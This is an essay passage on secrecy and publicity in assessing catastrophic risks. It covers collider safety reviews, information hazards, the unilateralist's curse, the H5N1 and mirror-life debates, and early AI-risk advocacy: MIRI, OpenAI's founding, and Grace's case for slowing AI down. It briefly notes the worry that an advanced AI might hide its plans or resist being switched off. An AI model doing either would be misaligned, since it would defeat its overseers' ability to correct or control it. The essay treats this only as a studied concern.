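Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to review the danger. One was Wilczek, whose letter had helped start the alarm, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts. The panel considered black holes, strangelets, and a collapse of empty space into a more stable state. Strangelets worried people most. A strangelet that absorbed ordinary nuclei could in principle convert the whole Earth into strange matter. This would require strange matter to be stable in bulk and small pieces of it to survive for a while. The collider would also have to make such a piece, and the piece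 would need a negative charge, since a positive one would repel nuclei. The panel thought each condition unlikely.

The panel also had evidence from the Moon, which has no atmosphere to protect it from cosmic rays. The panel estimated that iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator, without destroying the Moon. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. In the revised text of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues judged the catastrophes "firmly excluded" and saw no reason to delay.

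### Yudkowsky's case for secret assessment

In a 2008 blog post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that LA-602 was an honest attempt to find out whether the atmosphere would burn, whereas the Brookhaven report was a work of public relations. He thought scientists could no longer admit even a small, uncertain danger, because once the public was debating whether a project was worth the risk, the project had already lost. The only way to get a fair assessment, he said, was to classify the whole project, write the report for scientists alone and keep it from the public for fifty years.

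Yudkowsky quoted LA-602 as admitting a "distinct possibility" of some other kind of burning, but the wording in the scanned report is "distant probability", which is much milder. His broader point still holds, because the Brookhaven panel did not end its report with any comparable admission.

In one of several objections under the post, a reader suggested that funding explained the contrast better than secrecy did. Teller and his colleagues could mention a remaining risk, the reader argued, because a military project would be funded anyway, while the Brookhaven panel had no such assurance. The dates support this argument. LA-602 came more than a year after the first atomic test, so Teller and his colleagues were not asking permission for anything imminent, though larger bombs were under study.

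The same reader pointed out that secrecy also needs public consent. Voters would have to fund research after being told only that it might endanger everyone and that the details were secret. They accept this for weapons because they fear an enemy, but a particle collider protects nobody. It ought to be easier to persuade them to tolerate a risk they could read about. Yudkowsky was less hopeful, complaining in the discussion that opponents of technology use careful risk analysis to get research banned, which makes scientists reluctant to do such analysis.

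Another reader noted that a secret finding cannot help the public choose. If only a closed committee knows the odds, it also has to make the decision, and its members may have spent their careers on the project they are judging. This objection seems the most serious to me, because it applies even if secrecy makes scientists perfectly honest.

There is also little evidence that secrecy has this effect. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi privately that there was "not the remotest possibility" of igniting the atmosphere. The Manhattan Project's secret internal history attributed the impossibility to "science and common sense", but conceded that some philosophic possibility of destroying the Earth remained. People therefore wrote both cautiously and confidently about the same calculation in secret.

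The decision itself was also poorly reasoned. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, had been prepared to stop if the chance of disaster exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton told her it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". LA-602 contains no such probability and no way to derive one. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said decades later that Compton had made the number up. If Compton did use this threshold, he alone chose the acceptable risk of extinction for 2.3 billion people, and nobody outside the project could ask where the figure came from.

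In March 1946, five months before LA-602, Bethe discussed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whether air or water could explode. The question was therefore less secret than AI Impacts suggests by dating public knowledge of it to many years after the war.

Kapusta describes a review that was held in private and is a closer match to Brookhaven's. In the 1970s some physicists wondered whether the Bevalac, an accelerator at Berkeley, might create a super-dense form of matter that would swallow the Earth. Bernard Harvey, who ran the laboratory's nuclear science division, recruited a committee and sat on it himself. The committee met for a day and a half in January 1978 and agreed unanimously that the Bevalac would not create such matter and needed no special precautions. The surviving account, dated May 1979, is about a page long. Few physicists saw it, and when Kapusta asked the laboratory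 for a copy, its director's office could not find one.

The Berkeley committee had no public to reassure, yet it expressed no more doubt than the Brookhaven panel later did. Both relied on the Moon's survival, but the Brookhaven panel published its argument, so other physicists could look for the flaw in it.

### What outside readers found

They found one quickly. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so anything it creates keeps moving and might break up against the next nucleus before it could grow. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz pointed this out and based their own limit on exploding stars. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) then listed ways both limits could fail, but did not challenge the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets.

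The British physicist's larger complaint concerned what counted as safe. A limit of this kind is not an estimate of the risk. It says only that a greater risk would probably have left visible traces, such as a missing Moon, and the real risk might be zero. But if the limit is supposed to reassure people on its own, it has to be very low. Multiplying each one by a world population of six billion gives the largest expected number of deaths it allows:

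| Evidence and assumptions | Upper limit on risk over ten years | Expected deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favourable | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, main limit | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Moon, less favourable | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, least favourable | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

These lunar figures come from the panel's revised paper. In the first version the limits were ten times weaker, and the panel still said that the two weakest left "a comfortable margin of error". One of these was an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, observed that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a number. Applying the standards used for radiation hazards, he argued that the acceptable risk should be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if future generations are given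 no value.

After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues dropped the reassuring phrases and stated that they did not attempt to decide what risk was acceptable. The panel also conceded that someone willing to make strange enough assumptions could get around every limit based on observation, and relied on theory instead. Published criticism thus made the paper more honest than Yudkowsky's description suggests. But the correction reached few of the people whom the first version had reassured. Kent understood that the government had authorised the experiments partly on the strength of the first version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

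Public pressure probably encouraged the panel to overstate its case at first. NASA behaved similarly when protesters tried to stop the Cassini spacecraft, which carried 72 pounds of plutonium and was to fly past the Earth in August 1999. NASA put the chance of an accidental re-entry at less than one in a million, and the chance of one caused by a software error at three in a trillion, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Cassini passed safely, but weeks later NASA lost another spacecraft at Mars because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones.

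A Cassini accident would not have threatened humanity, since NASA estimated about 5,000 deaths. The misplaced confidence would matter far more for an extinction risk. Suppose a safety argument puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a trillion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a mistake, in which case the risk is one in 100,000. The total risk is then about one in 100 million, roughly 10,000 times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg developed this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). It is a strong reason to let hostile readers check the work.

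Critics of the Brookhaven review wanted to organise that hostility in advance. The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero proposed two teams, one to assess the danger objectively and the other to try to prove that the experiment was dangerous. Kent wanted limits on acceptable risk to be agreed before anyone built the machine, and wanted experts with no stake in it to join the debate. The judge Richard Posner went further in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, suggesting a federal board with the power to forbid experiments. Kapusta defended the panel, arguing that physicists enjoy attacking one another's calculations, but he understood why a lawyer would prefer two opposing sides.

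Publicity can harm the scientists too. Some physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, received death threats before it started the more powerful Large Hadron Collider in September 2008, according to Discover's *Letter to LHC Scientists*. Such threats give people a good reason not to discuss remote possibilities publicly. Still, it is hard to see what the world would have gained from a secret collider review. Nobody could use the published one to make a strangelet, so readers could improve its argument without increasing the danger, but biologists cannot count on their own risk reviews being as safe to publish.

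### True information that does harm

Nick Bostrom set out the main kinds of information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011). The term covers only true information that does harm or enables someone to do it. It excludes false rumours, which also do plenty of damage but can be countered with the truth.

Several of the kinds of information hazard Bostrom distinguished matter for dangerous biology. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. An attention hazard arises when publicity singles out a danger that anyone could already have read about. There are countless ways to do harm and most of them would fail, so experts who announce which possibility frightens them most shorten the search for one that would work.

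Warnings about a weapon have drawn terrorists' attention to it. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a close ally of Osama bin Laden, wrote in a memo that his organisation had become aware of biological weapons only when its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. The people issuing these warnings had presumably hoped to make a biological attack less likely. Al-Qaeda never managed to use such a weapon, so the warnings did less damage than they might have.

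Bostrom thought the benefits of knowledge usually outweigh its hazards, and that the best response to most such hazards is to do nothing. He did not conclude that scientists should keep more secrets in general. A short post published by the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, proposes debating strategy in public and withholding dangerous technical knowledge. It also says that anyone disclosing a risk should weigh the added chance of catastrophe against the chance that disclosure will prevent one.

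The division works well for data hazards. It does much less about attention hazards, because people can't debate strategy in public without naming the danger. It also doesn't help people assess a risk, since the critics who found the flaw in the Moon argument needed the technical details. A biologist who withholds the details must ask readers to trust her conclusion, and outsiders can learn little from a conclusion alone, as the Berkeley committee shows.

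### The unilateralist's curse

Somebody also has to decide what to withhold, and usually several people could publish the same thing. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described what tends to go wrong in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose 20 laboratories independently discover the same dangerous method. All of them want to do the right thing, which is to keep quiet, but each has a 5% chance of misjudging the matter and publishing.

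Any one laboratory will keep quiet with probability 0.95. The chance that all 20 do is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore 64%. In general, if N people each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that somebody makes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^N

The chance that at least one laboratory is wrong is 23% with five laboratories and over 99% with 100. To bring the chance for 20 laboratories down to 5%, each would have to be wrong only about once in 390 decisions. This problem arises even though nobody in the example is reckless, because the most optimistic member of the group decides for everyone, and as the group grows, that member is more likely to be badly wrong. The physicists' 1939 plan to keep fission papers out of the journals had this weakness, since one group in Paris could defeat it.

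The curse also works in reverse. Suppose 20 scientists have written a useful warning, and each can veto its release. If each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it too dangerous, there is a 64% chance that the public never sees it. If any of them could publish alone, someone almost certainly would. Freedom to publish is therefore better than a veto for a useful warning but worse for a dangerous recipe, and the scientists may disagree about which one they have.

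Bostrom and his colleagues suggested that people in this position should lean towards conforming with the group, and offered three ways to do it. They can share evidence and reasons to improve their judgements. If they cannot communicate, each can consider what it would imply if they alone favoured acting while others with similar information held back. They can also defer to a common procedure, such as a vote. If the 20 laboratories publish only when a majority favours it, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 64% to about one in two billion.

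That last figure is too optimistic because it assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Twenty virologists who trained in the same laboratories, compete for the same grants and admire the same journals may all misjudge a paper for the same reason. If they were always right or wrong together, the chance of release would be 5% whether they voted or not. Voting helps most when the voters differ, which is an argument for including people from outside the field. Conformity can also silence the one person who has noticed a real danger. Leo Szilard noticed one in the 1930s, when most of his colleagues thought a chain reaction improbable.

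### The bird flu papers

The flu virus H5N1 kills birds in large numbers and occasionally infects people. By 2011 about 60% of those with confirmed infections had died, but the virus did not spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether it could gain that ability. Each led a team that made a modified virus able to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both projects.

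Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The American government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review them. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. It had never before recommended this for a paper.

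In Bostrom's terms, the board was trying to contain a data hazard after the idea was already out. Fouchier had told a room full of scientists that such a virus was possible. The dispute over the board's request to censor his paper and one other then made both papers famous and spread the idea to the public.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work. They defended the research as important for public health and said they wanted time to explain its benefits and let governments discuss it. The pause lasted a year, and the researchers all kept to it. The biologists who stopped gene-splicing experiments in 1974 had also all kept to their pause, but the flu researchers stopped after getting the result that caused the alarm.

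Health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating might be unable to recognise a dangerous strain without the details the board wanted left out. The American government had no system for sharing those details with them alone, and its laws on exports and freedom of information made it hard to set one up. In February the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, mostly flu specialists, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

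At the end of March the board met again, reviewed revised papers and changed its mind. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. Members had heard new evidence that the results could help with surveillance and that the viruses were less dangerous than the board had thought. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained to the NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted, and that the experts who briefed the board had an interest in the research.

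Fouchier's account had changed over these months. In Malta he had emphasised how dangerous the virus was. In February, with publication in doubt, he told an American audience that it had not spread like wildfire among the ferrets and did not kill them when they caught it through the air. He blamed the press for the misunderstanding, perhaps rightly, but his case fits Yudkowsky's suspicion that scientists describe a risk differently once concern about it threatens their work. It also suggests that scientists can have an incentive to emphasise danger, since a frightening result attracts attention at a conference.

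The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The unilateralist's curse describes part of this history well. Two laboratories had reached similar results independently, so one team's silence would have achieved little. A board in Washington could advise but not forbid, and two journals and two governments each had a say. But a majority of a fairly varied board, rather than one rash optimist, eventually approved publication after long discussion, which is roughly what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend. Nobody is known to have misused the papers, which is reassuring but weak evidence about a danger that would last as long as the papers do.

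The board met too late to consider the more important question of whether anyone should have made the viruses. The NIH had approved the grants years earlier without public discussion. In March 2012 the government ordered agencies to review such research in advance, and from 2014 to 2017 it suspended funding for experiments that might make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous. A new review panel, which worked in private, then replaced the suspension. In 2019 journalists at *Science* revealed that the panel had approved more work by Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories. Secrecy about who had approved the work, and why, mainly protected officials, unlike secrecy about the viruses themselves, which might have protected the public.

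### Mirror life

The biologists who warned about mirror life in December 2024 had a great advantage over the flu board, because nobody had yet made a mirror organism. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left hand and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from one form of amino acid and their DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Some scientists had been working towards making one, out of curiosity and because mirror molecules might make long-lasting medicines.

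Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, was among them. She gave up the goal and joined 37 other scientists in publishing *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*, along with a technical report of almost 300 pages. The group included Nobel laureates and specialists in immunology, ecology and biosecurity. They warned that the defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that natural predators might not keep the bacteria in check. They could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They wrote that nobody should create mirror bacteria or fund the attempt unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe.

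Publishing the article was a deliberate decision to accept an attention hazard. Few people outside a small field had heard of mirror bacteria before it appeared, and within a day newspapers around the world had described them as a possible threat to all life.

The scientists' case for publishing rested largely on timing. They judged that making a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade, large investments and major technical advances. No lone attacker could use the article soon, but funders and laboratories could act on its warning while there was still a chance to stop the work, before anyone had a product, career or industry to defend. The scientists wanted researchers, governments, companies and the public to discuss the work. A private warning would have had trouble reaching every laboratory that might take up the idea, and scientists had already described the goal in print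 and won public grants for it.

I find this convincing for 2024, but the obstacles that made the announcement fairly safe should shrink as biology advances, and the publicity cannot be undone. The warning therefore has to lead to lasting restrictions before the technology becomes easy. Otherwise, it will have publicized a weapon to people who may later be able to build it.

The group also handled the unilateralist's curse better than most. Specialists from different fields, some with an interest in continuing the work, examined one another's arguments before anyone went to the press. They could not consult everyone, and people who join such a group may be more worried than those who decline. But unlike the Berkeley committee, they gave the people they had not consulted the means to disagree by publishing the long report.

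The disagreement that followed was mostly about where to stop. Few scientists defended making a complete mirror bacterium. But some of the earlier steps towards one are useful for medicine and basic research, and chemists who worked on mirror molecules objected to giving them up. Participants at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 discussed which steps to restrict. A ban on the final organism alone would be easy to agree on, but it might leave all the difficult work legal until somebody was close to finishing.

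Governments moved more slowly than the scientists. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium in 2025, but its recommendations are not binding. When the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reset its Doomsday Clock in January 2026, it listed mirror life among the threats and noted that the international community still had no plan to deal with it. Researchers had changed their plans within months of learning of the danger, which they could do without a treaty. But a voluntary promise covers only those who make it, and the group estimated that this one would have to hold for a decade or more.

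## AI risk as a specialists' subject, 2000–2022

People who worried about advanced AI in the 2000s and 2010s feared that somebody would eventually build a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, and then lose control of it. No such system existed, and nobody knew what would make one safe. So, unlike the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024, they could not say exactly what nobody should make. Most people who took the danger seriously did technical research, talked to AI developers or advised officials, and made little effort to persuade the public.

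Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and several philosophers and computer scientists warned about AI in newspapers, talks and popular books. But in 2022 a typical news outlet still ran perhaps a few articles on extinction from AI, compared with dozens or hundreds on climate change. Hardly anyone tried to recruit large numbers of people to demand action from their governments.

### The case against mass outreach

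The most serious objection to publicity was that it could start a race. A machine capable of taking control of the world would be enormously valuable to anyone who could make it obey, so describing the danger also draws attention to the reward. This attention hazard may be worse for AI than for biological weapons, because few people want to cause a plague, while many would like to own the most powerful machine in the world and expect to be careful with it.

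A campaign for restraint might also help reckless developers. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) collected objections she had heard to slowing AI down. One, from the blogger Scott Alexander, was that if campaigners slowed American companies, or shamed the developers who cared most about safety, more reckless people would build advanced AI first.

Ideas also lose accuracy as they spread. The main worry was that a system trained to pursue a goal might pursue it in ways its designers did not intend, and resist being switched off. A headline can turn that into a story about killer robots that hate people. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, wrote in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that he repeatedly met people who deeply misunderstood what its research was for, even after reading its papers. Voters who heard the argument third-hand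 might demand remedies that did not address the problem.

Early political campaigning over AI risk would be hard to undo. In dw2's *Opening Pandora's box* (2015), the technology writer David Wood described the fear that talk of an AI apocalypse might turn the public against the whole field, panic governments into shutting it down, or inspire another Unabomber, the American who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against modern technology. Dan Kahan's research suggests a less dramatic danger, that publicity would divide people along party lines. Advocates of patience could argue for waiting, since a campaign can always start later. But waiting has drawbacks too, which is why the mirror-life biologists spoke out before an industry had grown up around the work.

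Safety researchers also needed the goodwill of AI developers. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, predicted that a push for regulation would fail because nearly everyone likes technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected it to make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded Soares's institute in 2000, worried that spreading fear would alienate the top laboratories. With no law in place, only developers could put safety research into practice, so the harm of losing their cooperation might outweigh the benefit of winning over a million voters.

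Campaigners on AI risk also had nothing definite to ask for, whereas the atomic scientists of 1945 had a bill to stop. In 2018 Soares wrote that his institute was still confused about how to state the alignment problem, the problem of making AI do what people intend. A senator who asked in 2015 which law to pass would have heard little beyond a request for research money.

Some of these reasons could stop applying. The lack of a proposal would no longer be an excuse once somebody wrote one, and the fear of starting a race would matter little after the race had begun.

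### *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did more than any other to make the subject respectable. Much of it concerns the "control problem" of how people could keep control of a machine more intelligent than they are. Such a machine might hide its plans, or follow its instructions literally rather than as intended. Bostrom also reported surveys of AI researchers, whose average answers, as Wood summarised them, gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Those dates made the problem seem real but not urgent, which suited a strategy of patient persuasion.

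From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, held a private meeting of AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no media so that people could speak candidly, and nobody could share a participant's statements without permission. *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*, published soon afterwards, notes that they did not make the meeting public until it was over.

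All three founders of DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought in 2014, sat on the scientific organising committee. Musk and Bostrom spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Yudkowsky joined its panel. Other sessions covered jobs, self-driving cars and military robots, so researchers who thought superintelligence was nonsense still had reasons to attend.

The institute also published an open letter that month. It said AI might help eradicate disease and poverty, and that it was important "to research how to reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who both backed the letter, had given a much stronger warning elsewhere, that the creation of AI might be the last event in human history. According to the Future of Life Institute, the BBC, the *Financial Times* and many other outlets covered the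 letter. Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial.

Like Asilomar, the conference let specialists talk before the public could react. But the biologists at Asilomar agreed to restrict their own work, while the 2015 letter asked only for more research. AI developers could easily sign the letter, partly because its mild wording committed them to so little.

### OpenAI and the race argument

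Within a year, two people who feared AI had founded OpenAI to build it. Musk later sued the company, and the lawsuit made many of their emails public. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The emails offer a test of the claim that warnings can start a race.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk in an email that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

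A reader's comment on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)* says that Elon Musk and Sam Altman had each read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of AI, and met Bostrom at least once in 2015. Musk hoped OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google, according to Fortune (2023). In a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, he worried that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

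Altman and Musk also put the laboratory ahead of public advocacy. In June 2015 Altman suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the project was under way, when he expected more people to support it. Musk agreed, as Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows. That November Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, according to a timeline OpenAI later published. The company announced its founding in December.

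Fear of AI helped persuade two well-connected men to build it, which gives the race argument some support. But the warnings had reached them through a demanding book, personal meetings and, in Musk's case, a closed conference in San Juan. Ilya Sutskever, whom Musk helped recruit as a co-founder of OpenAI, had also attended the conference. Keeping the discussion among specialists did not prevent the race. It brought the warnings to people with the money and skill to build AI, and left out voters who might have wanted to restrain them.

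Warnings were not the only cause of OpenAI's founding. Google already owned DeepMind, so OpenAI joined an existing contest, and its founders might have done so for ordinary commercial reasons. The same thing happened in 2023, when Musk, who had left OpenAI, started a rival called xAI. Hagy (2023) observed that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a safe version.

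### MIRI keeps its research private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) insulated its work more than anyone else in the field. In November 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety.

Soares's main reason was that nobody could tell in advance which ideas were dangerous. A theory of safe AI might, he said, resemble interval arithmetic, which gives an upper and a lower bound for each calculation instead of a single number. This makes the answer more trustworthy but no faster to compute. In that case, MIRI should spread the theory as widely as possible. Or it might resemble probability theory, which cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but which researchers relied on to develop the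 programs that can. A theory like that might help people build more powerful AI, perhaps five or ten years later.

Soares also thought that openness was making his researchers think less well. They avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet worked out, and said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that secrecy makes scientists more honest about danger. Soares claimed, based on his researchers' own impressions, that it makes them more inventive.

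The policy covered research results, but Soares also rejected public persuasion. He wrote that MIRI's alignment work was "really genuinely" not outreach. He agreed that outreach could be very valuable, but thought that most work motivated by fears about AGI already consisted of trying to influence people, and that MIRI was better at research. He admitted that secrecy would make it harder to work with outsiders who shared the institute's interests.

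Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, thought the group's experiment in publishing less was useful because it would produce data on the effects of such a policy. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it also expected to publish less, for safety and security reasons.

A secret research programme is hard to evaluate because outsiders cannot see what it produced or what others would have done with it. MIRI's leaders came to believe that their alignment research had failed, and *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes the institute's later turn to policy and public outreach. The research might have gone no better in the open, but MIRI's case for secrecy was much weaker than Leo Szilard's in 1939. Szilard wanted to hide measurements that German physicists could have used at once, while Soares conceded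 that working AI researchers had no use for MIRI's theories.

### Grace's case for slowing down

A few people had argued for more openness all along. In 2015 Wood wanted novels and films to catch the public's attention, and articles and reviews to follow with a more balanced account. He hoped this would get more people thinking hard about AI without leading anyone to suspend the research. Others who did public awareness work before 2023 pointed out that a decade of books and talks had changed very little, so one clumsy article was unlikely to cause lasting damage. That is a fair answer to the fear of a single mistake, but it applies less to a large campaign, since a campaign big enough to change public opinion could also change it for the worse.

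Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts who had attended the Puerto Rico conference, published the fullest challenge on 22 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She had noticed that people who spent years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious, and that the subject was nearly taboo. She argued that people should stop ruling out a slowdown without thinking, though she did not insist that it was the right choice.

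She began with the race. In one of her simplified games, two sides each choose whether to build advanced AI. Building costs one unit. A side that builds alone takes ten units from the other, unless the AI destroys everything, in which case each side loses ten. If the chance of destruction is 50%, one side can expect these results on average:

| Its choice | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
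|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

The best choice depends on the chance of destruction, *p*. If the rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20*p*, which falls below zero once *p* passes 45%. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p*. As long as *p* is below 90%, that is better than the ten lost by holding back. Both sides should therefore always build when *p* is below 45% and never build when it is above 90%. Between those values, each side does best by copying the other, so two sides that trust each other can both hold back.

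Grace made up the payoffs, so these thresholds are not estimates for real AI, but the game does show how much the decision to build depends on what developers believe about the danger. A developer who puts the danger at 10% expects to gain seven units by building alone. Once that developer starts, a rival who puts it at 50% expects to lose less by building too than by holding back. Altman reasoned in much the same way about Google. One confident developer can draw cautious ones into a race. Better information about the danger might stop it by changing the confident developer's mind, which would make the race partly a reason to spread warnings.

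Grace also doubted that AI researchers would see a call for caution as a betrayal. In a survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity. People outside the safety community could still campaign without endangering anyone's friendships in the laboratories. Some worried that regulators would not understand AI, but Grace argued that ignorant regulators slow things down all the time, since obstructing something takes much less knowledge than making it work. That is true if delay is the only aim, but clumsy rules could also slow safety research or move AI work to places with no rules.

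Her examples of restraint included human cloning, nuclear power and a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium linked to 500,000 deaths a year. American regulators banned human trials of the vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s. These cases show that societies do hold back valuable technologies, sometimes too much. None of them offered a country or company the power that people expect from advanced AI, so they are weaker evidence that a slowdown in AI would last.

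Grace's evidence about the public was weaker still. She had never had trouble discussing the danger with strangers, including taxi drivers and a make-up artist who gave her a long speech about it. She suspected that the stubborn sceptics were mostly intellectuals on Twitter. But a driver loses nothing by agreeing with a passenger, and Grace herself noted that people did not seem to consider AI the world's most pressing problem. The public gave the issue low priority, and she offered little evidence on how to change that.

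### Cremer and Kemp on who should judge

Both sides of that argument were mainly concerned with what would work. A year earlier, Cremer and Kemp, who worked at institutes for the study of existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge, had asked what entitled such a small group to decide. Their argument against what they called the field's "techno-utopian approach" has four main steps.

The first objection concerns the approach's ethics, which combine three beliefs: that people should explore becoming something more than human, that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. Each is a minority view. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes the second belief. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men.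 Billionaires and technology millionaires paid for much of the research, and its ideas had reached the UN secretary-general and the British prime minister. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view may be correct, but think it risky to let one guide decisions for everybody.

These values then enter the definitions of existential risk. Toby Ord suggests that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its long-term potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether that potential is safe before deciding what it consists of.

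Cremer and Kemp also warn of drastic remedies, citing the history of emergency powers and Bostrom's essay on the "vulnerable world". The essay considers making everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones, watched by officials who could send in the police. Cremer and Kemp say the field meanwhile neglected the simpler option of not building dangerous technology. Its members were often willing to restrict risky biology but seldom AI, perhaps because advanced AI was part of the future they hoped for. Grace later noticed the same reluctance but attributed it mostly to pessimism and a wish to avoid conflict.

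Cremer and Kemp conclude that the field should admit people with different values, state its assumptions openly and submit its policy proposals to citizens' assemblies. They write that a uniform group of experts lobbying powerful people directly is "not a fair or safe way of traversing the precipice".

Defenders of the field replied that its priorities do not depend on such unusual ethics. Someone with no interest in space or in improving human nature might still want eight billion ordinary people to go on living on Earth for another 100,000 years. With lifetimes of 80 years, that makes ten trillion people. Even if each counts for only 1% as much as a person alive today, together they matter more than twelve times as much as the present population. This is a good defence of giving extinction a high priority, but it does not address Cremer and Kemp's fears about surveillance, which concerned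 which remedies are acceptable.

Other critics thought the paper exaggerated its opponents' views, and that Bostrom was only exploring a hypothetical case. Cremer and Kemp had anticipated the second objection, noting that Bostrom's essay appeared in a policy journal with a list of policy implications and that he promoted the idea in a TED talk. Critics also asked what it would mean to democratise research, since nobody expects a randomly chosen jury to estimate how an AI system will behave. The paper is clearer about who should approve policies than about who should study the risks, and its case for democracy is strongest on approval.

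### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, accepted part of this criticism, although they are sympathetic to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a major moral priority. They thought that a government acting on a strong version of this view would impose heavy burdens on living people for tiny reductions in risk, and would soon lose the support of most voters. They proposed justifying spending to prevent catastrophes the way the US government justifies spending on safer roads.

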